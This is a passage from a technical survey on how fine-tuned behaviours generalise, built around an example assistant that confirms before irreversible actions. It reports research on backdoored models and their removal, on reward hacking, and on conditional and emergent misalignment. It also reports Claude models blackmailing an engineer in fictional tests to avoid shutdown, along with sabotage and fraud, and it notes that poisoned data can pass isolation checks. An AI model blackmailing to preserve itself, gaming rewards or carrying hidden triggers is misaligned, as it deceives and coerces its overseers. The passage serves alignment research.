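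A small example shows why. Suppose that the word "delete" and the presence of a file path are both misleading. In one set of training conversations, their strengths as predictors are 0.8 and 0.2, and in another they are 0.2 and 0.8. Either feature alone looks unreliable, but their sum is 1.0 in both sets, so a rule that adds them together looks perfectly stable. In a third set, where both strengths are 0.3, the sum is 0.6 and the rule fails. In general, a misleading combination with weights $c$ goes undetected if

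$$c \cdot \mu_e = 1 \quad \text{for every environment } e$$

where $\mu_e$ lists the strengths in that environment. Each environment adds an equation and each misleading feature adds an unknown weight. There is usually a solution until the equations outnumber the unknowns.

The theorem doesn't set a minimum number of triggers for the assistant, because ordinary fine-tuning mixes all the data together and has no step that selects stable predictors, and a pretrained model is already more likely to learn some features than others. The theorem does fit the CoinRun result, in which adding one kind of level was enough to deal with one misleading feature.

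The same problem arises when language models are trained by reinforcement learning. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Rauba, Basart and Wells (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to build models that mixed several policies, each with its own behaviour on each kind of task. Reinforcement learning then favoured whichever policies earned the most reward on the training tasks. If every training task were a deletion, a policy that asks only before deletions would earn as much reward as the intended policy. The developer has to include a task where it earns less.

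### Finding the rule behind a series of triggers

A model that trains on many triggers can memorise them one by one or learn the rule that connects them. When Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer as different US presidents, each trigger was a string of digits that looked random but had the president's number in a fixed position. For example, "57201609" stood for Abraham Lincoln, the 16th president, because its fifth and sixth digits are 16.

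The model could fit the training data either by memorising the strings or by reading the two digits. It learned the rule with only some random seeds, so training on many triggers that follow an exact rule doesn't guarantee that a model will learn the rule.

The sudden jump in accuracy on held-out presidents came in the second pass through the data. Betley and colleagues compare it to grokking, in which a network that already fits its training data suddenly starts to generalise. A developer who stopped after one pass, or tried only one seed, could wrongly conclude that the triggers were a bad choice.

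Longer training brought the wanted generalisation here, but it brought misalignment in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments. Training loss was a poor guide to generalisation in the presidents experiment, and in the insecure-code runs the models had nearly learned the task before misalignment appeared. The assistant's developer therefore has to test held-out actions at several points during training, with more than one seed. The assistant may also improve less suddenly than the presidents models, because irreversibility is a matter of judgement and isn't marked by anything as simple as two digits in a fixed place.

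### When one trigger affects others

Sometimes training on a single trigger is enough. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) examined nine features of a prompt that can bias a model's reasoning, such as the order of the answer choices. The method trains a model to respond to a biased prompt as it would without the bias. Training against one bias also reduced biased reasoning for the other eight.

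The paper leaves the cause open. One possibility is that a single rule, "give the answer you would have given anyway", covers all nine biases. If so, the biases look different but are similar for the purposes of this training.

Irpan and colleagues later used the idea against jailbreaks (2025), which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and Wolf and colleagues adapted it to unusual tokens. In the latter study, success on one new kind of prompt didn't predict success on another. The trained OLMo model gave harmful answers to at most 1.0% of misspelled harmful requests, compared with 19.5% before training. But on two of three models, training to match outputs made a different type of attack more successful.

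Removing a behaviour from one trigger can also affect other triggers. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier et al., 2026) studied six models with up to eight backdoors each. The triggers were phrases of three rare words, and the behaviours included switching to French, writing in capitals, taking a negative tone and repeating a fixed sentence. To remove a backdoor, the researchers trained the model on ordinary text in which nothing unusual followed the trigger phrase.

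Removing one backdoor often suppressed others. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, removing the backdoor for German, capitals or lower case also suppressed the one for French. Training on ordinary text without trigger phrases had no such effect, so further training alone didn't explain the suppression. But the fixed-sentence backdoors survived the removal of the other kinds almost intact.

Bouger and colleagues compared the changes in each model's internal activity to find out when removal would spread. A backdoor stayed close to full strength until the change was close to what direct removal would have caused, and then it weakened sharply. A developer who checked only early in training might therefore see no side effects and miss a large one later.

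The triggers' similar form may explain part of the result, because a model could have learned to ignore any phrase of three rare words. Bouger and colleagues replaced the phrase that triggered a positive tone with a row of ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji one, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. They suspect that transfer between these two backdoors would have been limited anyway, so the test doesn't show how much the trigger's form matters.

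A correction to the assistant could go too far. If users complain that the assistant asks every time before emptying a temporary folder, the developer might train it to stop asking there. The same training could make it less likely to ask before payments, so the developer should test payments again afterwards.

### Training data unlike the test

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared close and distant training data for correcting a much broader behaviour. In fictional tests, earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it then took a harmful action in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

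| Training data | Size | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Situations like the tests, in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar situations, with more discussion of values and ethics in the replies | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

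In the advice data, the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only talked about it, whereas in the tests the assistant had to act, using tools. Although the advice data was therefore much less like the tests, it worked as well as a test-like dataset 28 times its size, and it gave better results on a wider assessment of the model's behaviour.

But the datasets differed in more than distance. To make the advice data, Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate of harmful actions was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. So unfamiliar situations weren't enough by themselves, and the content of the replies seems to have mattered more than distance.

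Variety in apparently irrelevant features also helped. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to some of the conversations used in reinforcement learning. Although the tools were never useful for the task, the model improved faster on the tests, by a small but noticeable amount. One explanation is that the model had learned to associate good behaviour with plain chat, because its safety training was almost entirely in that format.

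Training on situations like the tests also made the tests less informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this training and almost never resorted to blackmail. In situations far from that training, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained this way. Blackmail is also only one kind of failure. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four others in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

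The assistant's developer could borrow the idea of giving reasons by changing the training replies from "Shall I go ahead?" to "I can't restore this folder once it's gone. Shall I go ahead?" The loss covers the reply, so the model would have to learn to predict the reason as well as the question. That may strengthen the link between asking and irreversibility, though Kutasov and colleagues tested ethical reasoning, not one-line explanations.

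### Picking triggers for the deletion assistant

The developer can start by listing rules that fit the deletion conversations but would fail elsewhere. Suppose that in all of these conversations the user's first message directly orders the deletion of a file. The assistant might then have learned to ask only:

- when it sees the word "delete"
- before destroying data
- before changing stored files
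- in reply to a first message
- when the user has directly ordered the risky step

The next step is to check possible new triggers against the list. A trigger rules out a rule if the assistant should ask but the rule would have it act without asking. This table marks those rules "Out".

| Possible trigger | Word "delete" | Destroys data | Stored files | First message | Direct order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
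| The user's first message is "Wipe this disk" | Out | – | – | – | – | 1 |
| The user's first message is "Pay this invoice" | Out | Out | Out | – | – | 3 |
| Late in a long session, tidying a folder would erase the only copy of a report | Out | – | – | Out | Out | 3 |
| Late in planning a trip, the assistant reaches a booking with no refund | Out | Out | Out | Out | Out | 5 |

The booking should come first because it eliminates all five rules. The disk would be the easiest trigger to add, since the developer already has the tools to stage deletions, but it eliminates only one. If the rules aren't equally likely, the developer should give more weight to those the model seems more likely to learn. The developer can identify these quickly by fine-tuning on deletions alone and testing the possible triggers on the resulting model. Training on an action the assistant already asks about will teach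 it little, while an action it carries out without asking reveals a rule that still fits the data.

The developer then needs a new list, because adding a trigger creates new rival rules. An assistant trained to ask before deletions and bookings might learn to ask only before deleting something or spending money. Training it to ask before emailing every customer would rule that out, because sending the email does neither. Another rule will always name exactly the trained actions, as in the earlier probability calculation. But each new action makes such a rule longer, while "ask before anything irreversible" stays the same length and gains support from every example.

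The developer should also vary the examples of each trigger in wording, language, length, tools and position in the conversation, and use the same range for every trigger. If all the bookings came late in long sessions and all the deletions came at the start, the assistant could learn two separate habits. Close variants such as "erase" and "get rid of" add variety within one trigger, but they are no substitute for a new kind of action.

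These experiments don't give a number of triggers that suits every task. The developer can leave a few kinds of action out of training, such as publishing a post or giving someone access to an account. If the assistant asks about these actions more often after each new trigger, another is worth adding. If the rate stops rising while it is still low, the triggers probably share a feature that the developer has overlooked, and more conversations of the same kinds won't fix that.

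The procedure can't detect an assistant that asks before every action, because each new trigger is another case where the assistant should ask. Only contrast cases, in which the assistant should proceed without asking, can reveal this behaviour.

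## Adding contrast cases and the hidden conditions they can create

Contrast cases, such as requests to list files or move a picture to the Trash, discourage the assistant from asking before everything. To fit them as well as the deletion conversations, the model has to tell the two sets apart, and any feature that differs between them will do. The developer wants it to use irreversibility. Which other features it could use depends on where the contrast cases come from:

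| Source of contrast cases | A condition that would also separate the two sets |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat without tools | Ask whenever tools are available |
| Requests to list or rename files | Ask at the word "delete" |
| Requests to delete pictures by moving them to the Trash | Ask before deleting anything except pictures |
| A different team's data, with its own system prompt | Ask only under the first team's system prompt |

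The last condition would be the hardest to notice because the assistant would ask correctly in every test that reused the training prompt. Murray and colleagues traced several accidental triggers in Tülu 3 to similar differences between datasets.

### Narrowing and strengthening at the same time

In the simplest demonstration, from *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits. They then fine-tuned it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the wrong label, 7. The training data also included 2,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 with no patch in that corner.

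The network mostly learned to label the shapes 0 to 4 as 7. It gave that label to 83.5% of unpatched 0s to 4s, but to only 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. Clarke and colleagues then added 9,000 contrast cases, which were unpatched 0s to 4s with correct labels. The network stopped mislabelling unpatched digits, but it now labelled 60.5% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7.

Both changes have the same cause. In the first training set, the shapes 0 to 4 always came with the patch, so the network could use the shape and mostly ignore the patch. The contrast cases showed the same shapes with other labels, which left the patch as the only reliable sign of a 7. Replacing the contrast cases with the same number of correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s lowered the rate to 6.2%, so a larger dataset doesn't explain the rise.

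This could help the deletion assistant. Irreversibility corresponds to the patch, deletions to the digits 0 to 4, and payments to the digits that never had the patch in training. Adding file requests that the user can undo as contrast cases might therefore strengthen the link between irreversibility and asking, making the assistant more likely to ask before a payment. But if the contrast cases also lack some accidental feature of the deletion conversations, they could strengthen the link between that feature and asking.

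### Homeopathic learning in language models

Clarke and colleagues call the strengthening effect homeopathic learning, after the false belief in homeopathy that diluting a remedy makes it stronger. They found it in three experiments with language models:

- **Bird names:** The archaic names that made GPT-4.1 behave as if it were in the 19th century have little effect on Qwen3-8B. In the trigger examples, a user called Michael asked for a bird and got an archaic name. In the contrast cases, James or Alice asked and got a name still in use.
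- **Reward hacking:** In the trigger examples, the assistant gamed a user's stated scoring rule, for instance by defining a term with a string of keywords because the user rewarded keywords. A system prompt said that passing the grading script was its only goal. The contrast cases were the original model's normal answers to similar tasks, under a standard assistant prompt.
- **Number lists:** A copy of the model wrote the trigger examples under an instruction to answer only in German, for prompts that mentioned Michael. The lists contained no words. Fine-tuning on one model's outputs can nevertheless pass its traits to another, which researchers call subliminal learning. The contrast cases were lists written without the instruction.

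The table shows how often Qwen3-8B displayed the trait in answers to unrelated questions. The trait was a 19th-century persona, broad misalignment or answering in German.

| Experiment | Trigger in the question, no contrast cases in training | Trigger in the question, contrast cases in training | No trigger in the question, contrast cases in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% | At most 6.1% |
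| Reward hacking | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Number lists | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |

Adding contrast cases usually means training for longer, so Clarke and colleagues also trained on the German-derived lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture took. The model still never answered in German. With 20 times as many of these lists and no contrast cases, it answered in German at most 4% of the time. The reward-hacking experiment doesn't have this problem because every training set had 970 examples. A model trained on 194 trigger examples and 776 contrast cases was more misaligned under the special prompt than one trained on 970 trigger examples.

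Closely matched contrast cases had the largest effect. In the reward-hacking experiment, the rate was 15.7% with closely matched cases, 9.7% with general instructions and 6.0% with school maths problems. In the bird experiment, general instructions had no effect, and the best contrast cases gave the modern names of the same birds. The trigger also had to be present. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from the number prompts, the German answers disappeared in all nine versions they tried.

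The bird figures are probably too high. A person checked 220 answers that the judge model had counted as 19th-century and found a coherent persona in only 55.5% of them, although the other archaic fragments also appeared only for Michael. The reward-hacking effect is much smaller than the others, and the untrained model already gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time. All of these results come from small models. But they undermine the common practice of checking a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone, because a batch can pass that test and still change the model when combined with similar, harmless data.

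### A formula for the effect

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression that has two unknowns. One, $b_{\text{task}}$, is how much of the trait the model attributes to the task, such as continuing a list of numbers. The other, $b_{\text{trig}}$, is how much it attributes to the trigger, such as the name Michael. Leaving out random noise, training minimises

$$n_p(1 - b_{\text{task}} - b_{\text{trig}})^2 + (a + q\,n_c)\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + c\,b_{\text{trig}}^2$$

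The $n_p$ trigger examples contain both features and show the full trait, so they pull the sum of the two unknowns towards 1. The $n_c$ contrast cases contain the task without the trait, so they pull $b_{\text{task}}$ towards 0. The strength of this second pull depends on $q$, which runs from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for perfectly matched data. The constants $a$ and $c$ penalise moving away from the original model. Clarke and colleagues assume that $a$ is much smaller than $c$, because the task fills the whole example and the trigger is only a name.

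Write $r$ for the part of the trait that the model fails to fit, $1 - b_{\text{task}} - b_{\text{trig}}$. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives

$$n_p\,r = c\,b_{\text{trig}} = (a + q\,n_c)\,b_{\text{task}}$$

The three quantities $b_{\text{trig}}$, $b_{\text{task}}$ and $r$ add up to 1. Expressing all of them in terms of $b_{\text{trig}}$ and solving for it gives the share of the trait that appears when a new prompt contains the trigger but not the task:

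$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, it gives these results:

| Trigger examples | Contrast cases | Match ($q$) | $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | – | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0 | – | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.25 |

Without contrast cases, the model associates 30 times as much of the trait with the task as with the trigger, regardless of the number of trigger examples. With 5,000 matched contrast cases, the penalty is $50 + 5{,}000$ for using the task and 1,500 for using the trigger, so most of the trait moves to the trigger. With 5,000 trigger examples, the amount associated with the trigger has a limit of 0.77, which it almost reaches with 100,000 contrast cases.

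The formula matches the general pattern of the results, but several results contradict it. Gemma 3 4B, another small model, started answering Michael in German after training on about 50,000 of the lists without contrast cases, and always did so with 200,000, although the formula predicts that trigger examples alone can never transmit the trait. The formula also predicts that more examples of both kinds will raise $L$, but when a misaligned model wrote the lists, the misalignment rate was 70% with 4,743 trigger examples and 95,257 contrast cases, and only 26% with 150,000 of each.

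The formula also leaves out batching and the method for updating weights, both of which affected the results. Models learn from small batches of examples, and the German effect weakened when batches contained fewer than one trigger example on average. Gemma learned the trait with AdamW, a standard method that adapts the step size for each weight, but never with plain gradient descent.

### Behaviour that ordinary tests miss

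Training on insecure code or bad medical advice can make a model broadly misaligned without any contrast cases. Mixing in good examples makes the model look much better, but it can still behave badly on prompts that resemble the bad examples. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment.

Their poisoned fish recipes show the effect with closely matched data. When these made up 20% of the training recipes and the rest were harmless dishes without fish, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions and did as well as before on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. But it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when a question about making a quick buck mentioned the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when a bored user was on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

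The good examples don't have to resemble the bad ones. Dubiński and colleagues also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat, and then asked the standard questions with and without a system prompt that told the model to write its answer as a Python string:

| Model | Insecure code in the training data | Misaligned, standard questions | Misaligned, answer as a Python string |
|---|---|---|---|
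| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

For GPT-4o, replacing a tenth of the code with chat made the standard test look almost clean, but replacing four fifths barely changed the result of the other test. For some questions, the rate peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code, so a developer can't assume that further dilution always helps.

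Training on good data afterwards worked better. When GPT-4o was trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, its misalignment fell to about 0.1% on the standard questions and 0.41% with the Python prompt. The remaining misalignment came from two of the eight questions. A score near zero after corrective training, like the one OpenAI got with 120 examples of secure code, doesn't rule out a similarly small amount of remaining misalignment.

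In the educational control, users asked for insecure code to teach with, and wider misalignment mostly did not appear. Dubiński and colleagues ran a similar test on models trained on this data, wrapping the standard questions in a note about preparing class materials for a legitimate purpose. With the note, GPT-4.1 models gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with almost never without it. GPT-4o models did so only 0.3% of the time. A harmless reason for the code therefore reduces the spread of misalignment, but in GPT-4.1 that reason can become a trigger for it.

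Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes both a general tendency and context-specific tendencies. In the invented example $f = 3b + cm$, good answers to non-medical questions would push the general weight $b$ back towards zero and leave $c$ to produce the bad medical advice. In real models, however, the misbehaviour that appears when a prompt looks like a coding task isn't limited to code, and can include dangerous advice and extreme political views.

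### Inoculation prompting

Sometimes every available example combines a behaviour the trainer wants with one they don't. The trainer can then use inoculation prompting, which deliberately creates a condition. During training, they add an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, so that the model associates the behaviour with the instruction. They then remove the instruction before people use the model.

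Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. When the prompts included an instruction about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals. They also found that using the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" while training models on insecure code greatly reduced misalignment on other topics, though the models still wrote insecure code. In separate published research, Anthropic used the same method on models that learn to pass coding tests by cheating.

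The proposed explanation is that the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so training changes the model less. Each example shifts the log-odds of the behaviour in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives it. If the model would answer in Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 95% of the time with it, the first example would shift the log-odds about 20 times as much without the instruction (0.99 compared with 0.05).

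Two other results support this. An instruction that described insecure code worked, but a similarly worded one that left out the flaw did not. Tan and colleagues also taught a model invented associations, such as an assistant called Alice writing in capitals. Inoculation prompts that relied on these associations worked only after the model had learned them.

Inoculation also leaves a condition under which the model still shows the unwanted behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues used a dataset in which 90 answers matched facts about Adolf Hitler's life. When a question about their name included the formatting request from training, models trained without inoculation called themselves Hitler in 31% of answers. Training with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" cut this to 1% or less in seven of ten training runs. But when the researchers put the prompt back at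 test time, the rate was close to 100%.

Other prompts also brought the persona back. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate ranged from 0% to 90% across training runs. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could trigger it. A different inoculation prompt, which mentioned a well-known 20th-century person, suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts revived it. The wording of the inoculation prompt can therefore affect how broad the hidden condition is. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* suggests that such triggers are hard to guess because they depend on whether a prompt produces internal activity like that of the inoculation prompt, which similar wording only partly predicts.

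The source of the training answers also matters. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers, with an inoculation prompt that asked for them. When another model wrote the answers, the same prompt later produced misalignment 21.6% of the time. When GPT-4.1 wrote them itself, the rate was 11.6%, and similar or opposite prompts produced none. Training on self-written answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. DeepSeek-V3.1 also did better when the training data included the reasoning behind each answer, with a rate of 3.1%, compared with 6.3% when the researchers removed it.

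Other researchers have tried to close the gap or avoid it. Gautam and Shah, in *Sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting*, added a round of consistency training, which teaches a model to respond to an altered prompt as it would to the plain one, and found less leftover misalignment. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters Improve Upon Inoculation Prompting*, replaced the instruction with a LoRA adapter trained on the unwanted behaviour. They froze this adapter while training a second one on the task, then discarded the first.

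### Is inoculation just a change of prompt?

Any fixed text that appears in every training prompt could become a condition for the trained behaviour, regardless of what the text means. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, argue that this effect, which they call conditionalisation, accounts for part of inoculation's apparent success. If a model ties everything it learned to the training prompt, removing the prompt will weaken both the unwanted behaviour and the wanted one.

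They tested the idea with prompts unrelated to the behaviour, such as a statement that Venus spins clockwise. In most of their settings, these prompts also suppressed some of what the model had learned. Ordinary inoculation prompts often weakened the wanted behaviour, as Tan and colleagues had seen when their Spanish instruction made GPT-4.1 worse at learning to write in capitals. Rewording the inoculation prompt in thousands of ways made it harder for the model to tie its behaviour to one text. The wanted behaviour then recovered, but in most settings some of the unwanted behaviour also returned.

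Conditionalisation can't be the whole explanation. In Tan and colleagues' insecure-code experiment, irrelevant prompts did not prevent misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3% in three models with 6.9 billion parameters, a larger reduction than placebo prompts produced. Some of the protection remained when the inoculation prompt was present in the test. If the model had simply tied its misbehaviour to that prompt, including it in the test should have removed the protection completely.

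Both effects therefore seem real, and their sizes vary with the data and the prompt. A trainer can estimate how much conditionalisation contributes by training a second model with an irrelevant prompt of similar length.

### Stratified inoculation

Ordinary inoculation includes no contrast cases, because every training example has the same instruction. The training data contains no examples of the wanted behaviour without the instruction, or of an ordinary prompt answered without the unwanted behaviour. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) add both, using a method they call stratified inoculation prompting.

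In one of their six experiments, the trainer wants a model to answer in French, but most of the examples are in French and in capitals. Answers that contain capitals get the inoculation prompt "You write every response in ALL CAPS". A small set of clean French answers gets other prompts:

- a neutral request to be a supportive assistant
- an unrelated fact about snow leopards
- an instruction to use lowercase letters
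- an order to reject the instruction about capitals

In an earlier post, Dymkiewicz and colleagues report that 3,750 of 5,000 training slots went to mixed examples and 1,250 to clean ones. Only 250 of the clean examples were distinct, so each appeared about five times on average, often with different prompts. The clean set made up 5% of the data by distinct examples and 25% of the training slots.

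In all six experiments, Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that their method led to less unwanted behaviour than ordinary inoculation under prompts that didn't ask for it. The models also kept more of the wanted behaviour on average, and emergent misalignment was lower in all three experiments that involved harmful advice. Repeating the clean examples explains only part of the gain, since ordinary inoculation with the same repeats still did worse. But repeating a 5% set of clean examples controlled the unwanted behaviour about as well as using distinct clean examples for 25% or 50% of the data.

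Sorting examples with the unwanted behaviour into the clean set by mistake made that behaviour much more common under ordinary prompts. The opposite error, using the inoculation prompt with clean examples, did little harm, so a trainer who is unsure about an example should include the prompt.

Stratified inoculation, like the reward-hacking experiment, puts bad examples under one prompt and similar good examples under others. Clarke and colleagues' results suggest that this could strengthen the behaviour under the inoculation prompt. Dymkiewicz and colleagues compared emergent misalignment between the two methods only under a standard assistant prompt, so their comparison doesn't show whether this happens. They report that users can still get the unwanted behaviour by asking for it.

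Clean examples that contain the trigger can weaken that link, because they make the trigger a worse predictor of the behaviour. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced up to half of the answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones, the unwanted behaviour under that prompt fell roughly in proportion. For the deletion assistant, "delete this picture" is such an example, because it contains the word "delete" but needs no confirmation. Clean examples without the trigger make it a better predictor, so if the developer's only contrast cases are requests to list files, they could strengthen the dependence on the word.

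### Can a trigger confine a behaviour without contrast cases?

Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, found that it can. Saxena fine-tuned three models on nothing but harmful advice. Each prompt told the model to write its answer between a start tag and an end tag, and each training answer did so. The test used eight standard questions, with and without the instruction:

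| Model | Training data | Misaligned without the instruction | Misaligned with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Medical | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Medical | 0.2% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Medical | 1.0% | 12.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Financial | 16.25% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Financial | 13.75% | 21.25% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Financial | 6.25% | 32.5% |

After training on the medical data with no trigger, the same models gave misaligned answers 9.5–23.5% of the time. Adding all the good medical advice in the dataset (423 examples, compared with 1,247 harmful ones) to the triggered data made almost no difference. The models then gave misaligned answers 0.2–0.5% of the time without the trigger instruction and 11.8–21.8% of the time with it. Saxena concludes that the trigger alone is enough to make the misalignment conditional. Reworded instructions still produced misalignment in about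 10–11% of Qwen's answers, so the condition wasn't limited to one exact string.

Other experiments show that this is not a general rule. Tan and colleagues added a meaningless marker to the system prompt of every insecure-code example, but this did not stop GPT-4.1's misalignment from spreading. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* also predicts that trained behaviour will be only weakly confined to the training context when that context leaves a model close to its default persona. Clarke and colleagues got a result in between when they trained Qwen3-8B on risky financial advice with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in every system prompt. On a longer list of 56 questions, the model gave misaligned answers 53.4% of the time with the prompt and 11.3% without it. A model trained without the prompt gave misaligned answers 54.0% of the time.

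The kind of trigger may explain much of the difference. Saxena's instruction changes the answer as well as the question, because every harmful training answer starts with a tag. The model could tie its misbehaviour to the tag it has just written. Neither a system prompt about evil nor a meaningless marker adds such a tag to the answer. In the regression formula, a more prominent trigger means a smaller $c$. If $c$ were 50, the same as $a$, then $L$ would be 0.50 instead of 0.03 with 5,000 trigger examples and no contrast cases. An experimenter could test whether the tag sets off the misbehaviour by starting the model's answer with it but leaving the instruction out of the question.

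The test questions may explain part of the gap between medicine and finance. Saxena attributes the gap to the overlap between financial ideas and general knowledge. But one of the eight questions asks how to make a quick buck, and a model that gave risky advice only on that question would score 12.5%. The financial figures also look less precise than the medical ones. They are all multiples of 1.25%, which suggests 80 answers per test rather than the 400 that Saxena describes.

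Clarke and colleagues found that the evil-assistant prompt no longer reliably confined the misalignment when they trained with a higher learning rate. Adding 30,000 general examples without the prompt restored the separation: 49.4–54.2% of answers were misaligned with the prompt and 3.3–5.4% without it. A meaningless tag worked nearly as well in the same setup, with 38.7–43.5% of answers misaligned with the tag and at most 3.6% without it. A trigger can sometimes confine a behaviour by itself, but contrast data made the confinement far more reliable in these experiments.

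Varying the trigger had the opposite effect. When Clarke and colleagues used 16 wordings of the evil-assistant prompt instead of one, without contrast cases, misalignment outside the prompt rose from 11.3% to 24.2%. That is a drawback for someone trying to contain bad behaviour, but the deletion assistant's developer wants the habit of asking to spread. Varying the wording of the system prompt across the deletion conversations may help the assistant keep asking when a customer writes a new prompt.

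## Constraining the training itself

If the deletion assistant's developer can't collect examples involving payments or bookings, or even good contrast cases, they can still change how the model learns from the deletion conversations. They can add a regulariser, which is a penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour or weights. They can also train only part of the network, or train the model to answer two versions of a prompt alike. Some of these methods need extra prompts, but none need newly written replies, because the model's own outputs serve as the reference.

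### Penalising changes in the model's answers

The most common penalty uses the KL divergence, as Soligo and colleagues did to get a model that gave bad advice only on medical questions. For a prompt $x$, it compares the fine-tuned model $p_\theta$ with the original $p_0$ across every possible next token $y$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_y p_0(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{p_0(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

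The divergence is zero if the probabilities haven't changed, and $\lambda$ again sets the strength of the penalty. Some methods swap the two models in the formula.

The penalty does not depend on whether a change is good or bad. Suppose the original model asks for confirmation before half of all payments. A fine-tuned model that asks before 90% of them and one that asks before 10% both have a divergence of 0.51 from the original.

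The trainer also has to choose which prompts to measure the divergence on. In the invented example $f = 3b + cm$, let $f$ now be the tendency to ask for confirmation, with $m$ equal to 1 for deletions and 0 for payments. The trainer tries to raise $f$ from 0 to 1 on deletions. The table uses the squared change in $f$ as a simple substitute for the KL divergence, with $\lambda = 1$.

| Prompts with the penalty | $f$ on deletions | $f$ on payments |
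|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.9 |
| Deletions | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Payments | 1 | 0 |

A penalty on deletions weakens the habit everywhere, while a penalty on payments confines it to deletions.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, measured the divergence on the training prompts themselves. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four kinds of subtly harmful answers, then tested it on general questions and on new questions from the same field.

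| Training data | Misaligned on general questions, no penalty | Misaligned on general questions, KL penalty | Misaligned in the trained field, no penalty | Misaligned in the trained field, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty cut the spread by at least 90% in every case, but it also cut the trained behaviour by 31–62%. The spread fell further than one would expect from the invented example. This may be because an answer counts as misaligned only if it scores below a fixed threshold, so a modest improvement can move many answers above it.

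A trainer who can add some general data may do better. Kaczér and colleagues mixed in 5% harmless examples, chosen because misaligned models assigned them much lower probability than the aligned model did. This reduced the spread by 94% on average and left the trained behaviour about as strong as before.

The penalty can also stop a model from learning a harmless task. Kaczér and colleagues invented an algebra exercise in which symbols such as + and × swapped meanings. On the three versions with swapped symbols, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30–38% accuracy, while fine-tuning with the penalty reached 0–1%, the same as no training. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, where accuracy was 44.6% with it and 41.6% without. It seems to have blocked the algebra because that task contradicted the model's habits, whereas Faroese was merely unfamiliar. If the original model usually deletes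 files without asking, a strong penalty on the deletion conversations could therefore prevent the assistant from learning to ask at all.

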